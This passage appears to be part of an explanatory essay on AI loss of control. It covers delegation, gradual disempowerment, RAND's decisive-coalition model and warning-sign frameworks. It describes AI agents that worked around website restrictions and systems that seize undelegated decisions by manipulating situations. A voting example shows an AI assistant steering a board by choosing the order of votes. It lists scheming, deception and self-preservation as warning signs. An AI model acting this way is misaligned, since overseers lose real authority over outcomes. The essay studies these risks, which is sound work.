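Under the EU's and the International AI Safety Report's definitions, nobody lost control, because the system did what the owners asked and would have stopped when told to. Its behavior probably wouldn't even count as a deviation, because Stix and colleagues use that word for systems that depart from what people intended. Chin and colleagues could say that the owners lost control, because the owners could no longer get what they wanted.

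The owners had the right to stop but didn't know when to use it, so better ways of shutting down AI systems would not have helped them. If they had tested demand after the first stage, they might have lost only €10 million and kept the brewery.

Suppose a city lets an AI system plan and run its power grid. Fifteen years later, bills are lower and power cuts are rarer than they would be under human planners. But the planners have retired, and switching the system off would black out the city. This is a loss of control under the EU's definition, and also under the International AI Safety Report's if the city has no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues exclude this case because they consider only harmful outcomes.

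Whether this city has a problem depends on what might happen next. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same review, uses the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which a single trigger could cause a serious loss of control, although none has happened yet. It says this state can arise when people deliberately give a system wide access in a high-stakes setting, which is delegation, or when the system expands its own access.

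One can put a rough price on the city's position. Say the system saves €20 million a year compared with human planners. Each year there is a 2% chance that it goes wrong for good, and from then on it costs €30 million a year more than they would. Over 30 years, ignoring interest:

| | Average gain from delegating |
|---|---|
| The city can return to human planners after one bad year | €432 million |
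| The city can't return | €214 million |

The city is better off delegating in both cases, and there is a 55% chance that nothing goes wrong in the whole period. But being unable to reverse the delegation halves the city's expected gain. The city should therefore be willing to spend up to about €7 million a year to keep a team that could take over, even though residents who look only at their bills would see that team as a waste.

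The sum leaves out a further harm, which is that residents can no longer change the system's goal. If they later decide that they would rather bury the cables than have lower bills, the system will keep pursuing lower bills.

### Decisions that nobody handed over

So far, somebody has always chosen to delegate. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), which lays out a case for AI as a threat to humanity's future, includes decisions that nobody delegated:

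1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give them most decisions where competence matters.
3. AI systems can often take further decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their skill lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. A future that people don't control will be bad by human standards.

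The third step is the best reason to think the broader framing describes more than bad delegation. A delegator can ask whether a system is competent and loyal before handing over a decision, but she can't do this for a decision she didn't know about. This year's agents that worked around restrictions on real websites made small decisions of this kind, though they mostly exploited access that people had left open and didn't need superhuman skill.

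The main counterargument AI Impacts lists is that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that far outperforms them. For example, a driver who lets a route planner choose every turn still chooses the destination. This is a good reply when the owner can easily judge the result, as a driver can, but a ministry may not know for ten years whether its strategy was right.

AI Impacts quotes an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that fits strategic decisions better. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He can't easily tell from interviews, trial periods and references which applicant has his interests at heart and which only knows how to seem that way. The child has no adult allies, but people might find allies in other AI systems if those systems don't share the same faults.

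The fifth step is the weakest, because it treats control as necessary for a good outcome. The city with the well-run grid shows that people can fare well without control for a time. The argument is incomplete without a reason why they wouldn't continue to.

### Harm from many sensible delegations

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. A government that depends on taxes from workers has reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content.

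If AI systems do the work, a state can live on taxes from AI profits and has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Companies that insist on human oversight fall behind those that don't. As the AI-run companies grow richer, they buy influence over laws and public opinion, which makes the trend harder to stop. All of this can happen without any AI system scheming.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or even get richer, but they have a shrinking say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

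The retailers who all opened in the same town each made a mistake, but here every delegator could be right about its own system and still contribute to an outcome that none of them wants, so better calibration wouldn't prevent it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts' views, places "delegating key decisions to AI systems" under loss of human agency and autonomy. One of the experts suspected that interactions among millions of agents could be a main cause.

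In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make this erosion measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their central concept is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a matter if they agree. They propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be, and who is in them.

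A board of five that decides by majority shows how this works. Any three members who agree can decide, and there are ten possible trios:

| AI members on the board | Trios with only humans | Trios with only AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first AI member removes six of the ten ways for humans to decide by themselves, even though humans still hold four of the five seats.

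Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which people lose influence. Fewer of them take part in decisions, AI systems gain a say, or AI systems shape which options people see. This last mechanism, agenda control, needs no seat at all. Suppose three directors rank a move abroad, a takeover and cost cuts as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Abroad | Takeover | Cuts |
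| Director 2 | Takeover | Cuts | Abroad |
| Director 3 | Cuts | Abroad | Takeover |

In votes between two options, the directors prefer moving abroad to the takeover, the takeover to cuts, and cuts to moving abroad, each time by two to one. If an AI assistant has them vote first between the takeover and cuts, and then between the winner and moving abroad, the company moves abroad. Each of the other two options would win under a different order, so the assistant determines the outcome by choosing the order, even though every director votes freely.

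In the model's end state, a single smallest coalition decides everything. A human dictator would fit that description too, so it also matters who belongs to the coalition. The mathematics describes what a loss of agency would look like but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests watching how often people overrule AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. He gives three reasons the end state might be permanent: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many institutions would be costly.

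The experiments on oversight show a weakness in these measures. A human who approves everything still counts as a member of a coalition, so requiring a minimum number of humans protects their formal authority better than their real authority. A fall in how often humans overrule the AI is also ambiguous unless someone plants bad recommendations to see whether people still catch them.

### Doubts that such erosion is a catastrophe by itself

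*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, makes the most detailed case against Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that the convincing versions of their scenario either depend on disloyal AI or end with a few people holding most of the power, which is a serious but different danger. Even without wages, it says, people would still own companies and land, and loyal AI systems could invest for them. Governments could tax AI systems' earnings. Truthful AI advisers would warn the leaders of the main states and AI companies that they were about to lose power, and those leaders are few enough to reach an agreement.

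Another objection in the notes is that a handover may not be a loss. If AI systems are loyal and more competent, letting them decide could give people more "effective control", in that they would get more of what they want. And because the process is gradual, people could respond as problems appear. The notes include a guess that everybody losing power despite loyal AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from disloyal AI.

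Much of this argument is persuasive as it applies to the people at the top. It is less reassuring for everyone else, as the notes partly acknowledge, because most people own little and don't run a state. It also depends on AI systems staying loyal throughout, which nobody can yet verify. The notes describe a scenario, presented as more plausible than expected, in which about 20 leading AI companies compete and most customers come to prefer systems that play down the danger.

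Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts the story for a different reason. He thinks it leaves out strikes, protest movements, political conflict and other resistance, so that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real technological change has branched and reversed. His criticism is fair against any claim that the slide is inevitable. But people can oppose only what they notice, and agenda control makes it difficult to notice. Jedlička himself also expects the resistance to bring major conflict.

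Part of the dispute is about how bad a loss of power has to be to count as an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who separates three kinds of disempowerment and argues that many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of that. As Chin and colleagues summarise him, AI systems might dominate people, make them unable to get what they want, or merely play the main part in shaping the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats delegation as an existential concern when people permanently lose the means to revise it. By that standard, the city with the AI-run grid has a problem but not an existential catastrophe, as long as it could train new planners.

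### Attempts to make the phrase testable

Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from safety engineering called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed. Applied to the coffee-machine maker that entered a neighbouring country, the analysis would go roughly like this:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the states that could lead to them. The company could run out of money if it keeps investing after the market has turned.
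2. Draw who gives orders to whom, and what information comes back.
3. Look for orders that would do harm if they came, failed to come or came at the wrong time, such as a late decision to withdraw.
4. Ask what could cause each one, such as sales figures that hide a rival's new contracts with retailers.

An analyst might discover at the second step that the AI system that recommended the market also summarises sales in that market for the board. The board then has no independent way to learn whether the recommendation was wrong. This finding is useful, takes little work, and doesn't require a theory of the system's goals.

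Barrett and colleagues don't try to address alignment with their method, and they leave several harder cases for later work, including multiple AI agents, systems that nobody in particular controls, and decisions that humans and AI make jointly. A board with an AI adviser often makes decisions of this last kind.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It defines loss of control as a state in which a system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can't prevent, constrain or undo the results. It lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behaviour.

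Warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any of these signs, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work and the harm is widespread. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The criteria for level 4 are widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The summary doesn't make clear whether one of these is enough or all are necessary. The PocketOS deletion might qualify by itself if one is enough, but it clearly doesn't if all are necessary. Two ministries could therefore announce different levels for the same incidents.

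The three approaches would catch different failures, judging by what each one measures:

| Failure | Hazard analysis | Warning signs | RAND's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Often, if poor data or slow feedback causes it | No | No |
| Misstated confidence | If the analyst asks how anyone checks the forecasts | Only if it is deceptive | No |
| Advice shaped by what pleases or pays | Sometimes, by exposing a missing independent check | Yes, if someone recognises it as manipulation or a wrongly learned goal | No |
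| Scheming | Only indirectly | Yes, if someone observes it | Only its effect on who decides |
| Many delegators sharing one error | No | No | No |
| Gradual loss of influence | Partly, within one organisation | Mostly not, if systems stay within their authorised limits | Yes |

The brewery's adviser would have set off none of the seven warning signs. A government that relied only on these signs could truthfully report a low level while its ministries followed honest, confident and wrong advice.

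None of the three would catch the retailers' shared error, because that requires comparing the advice competitors receive, which they keep secret. The model's supplier may be the only company able to see that twelve customers asked the same question and got the same town as the answer.
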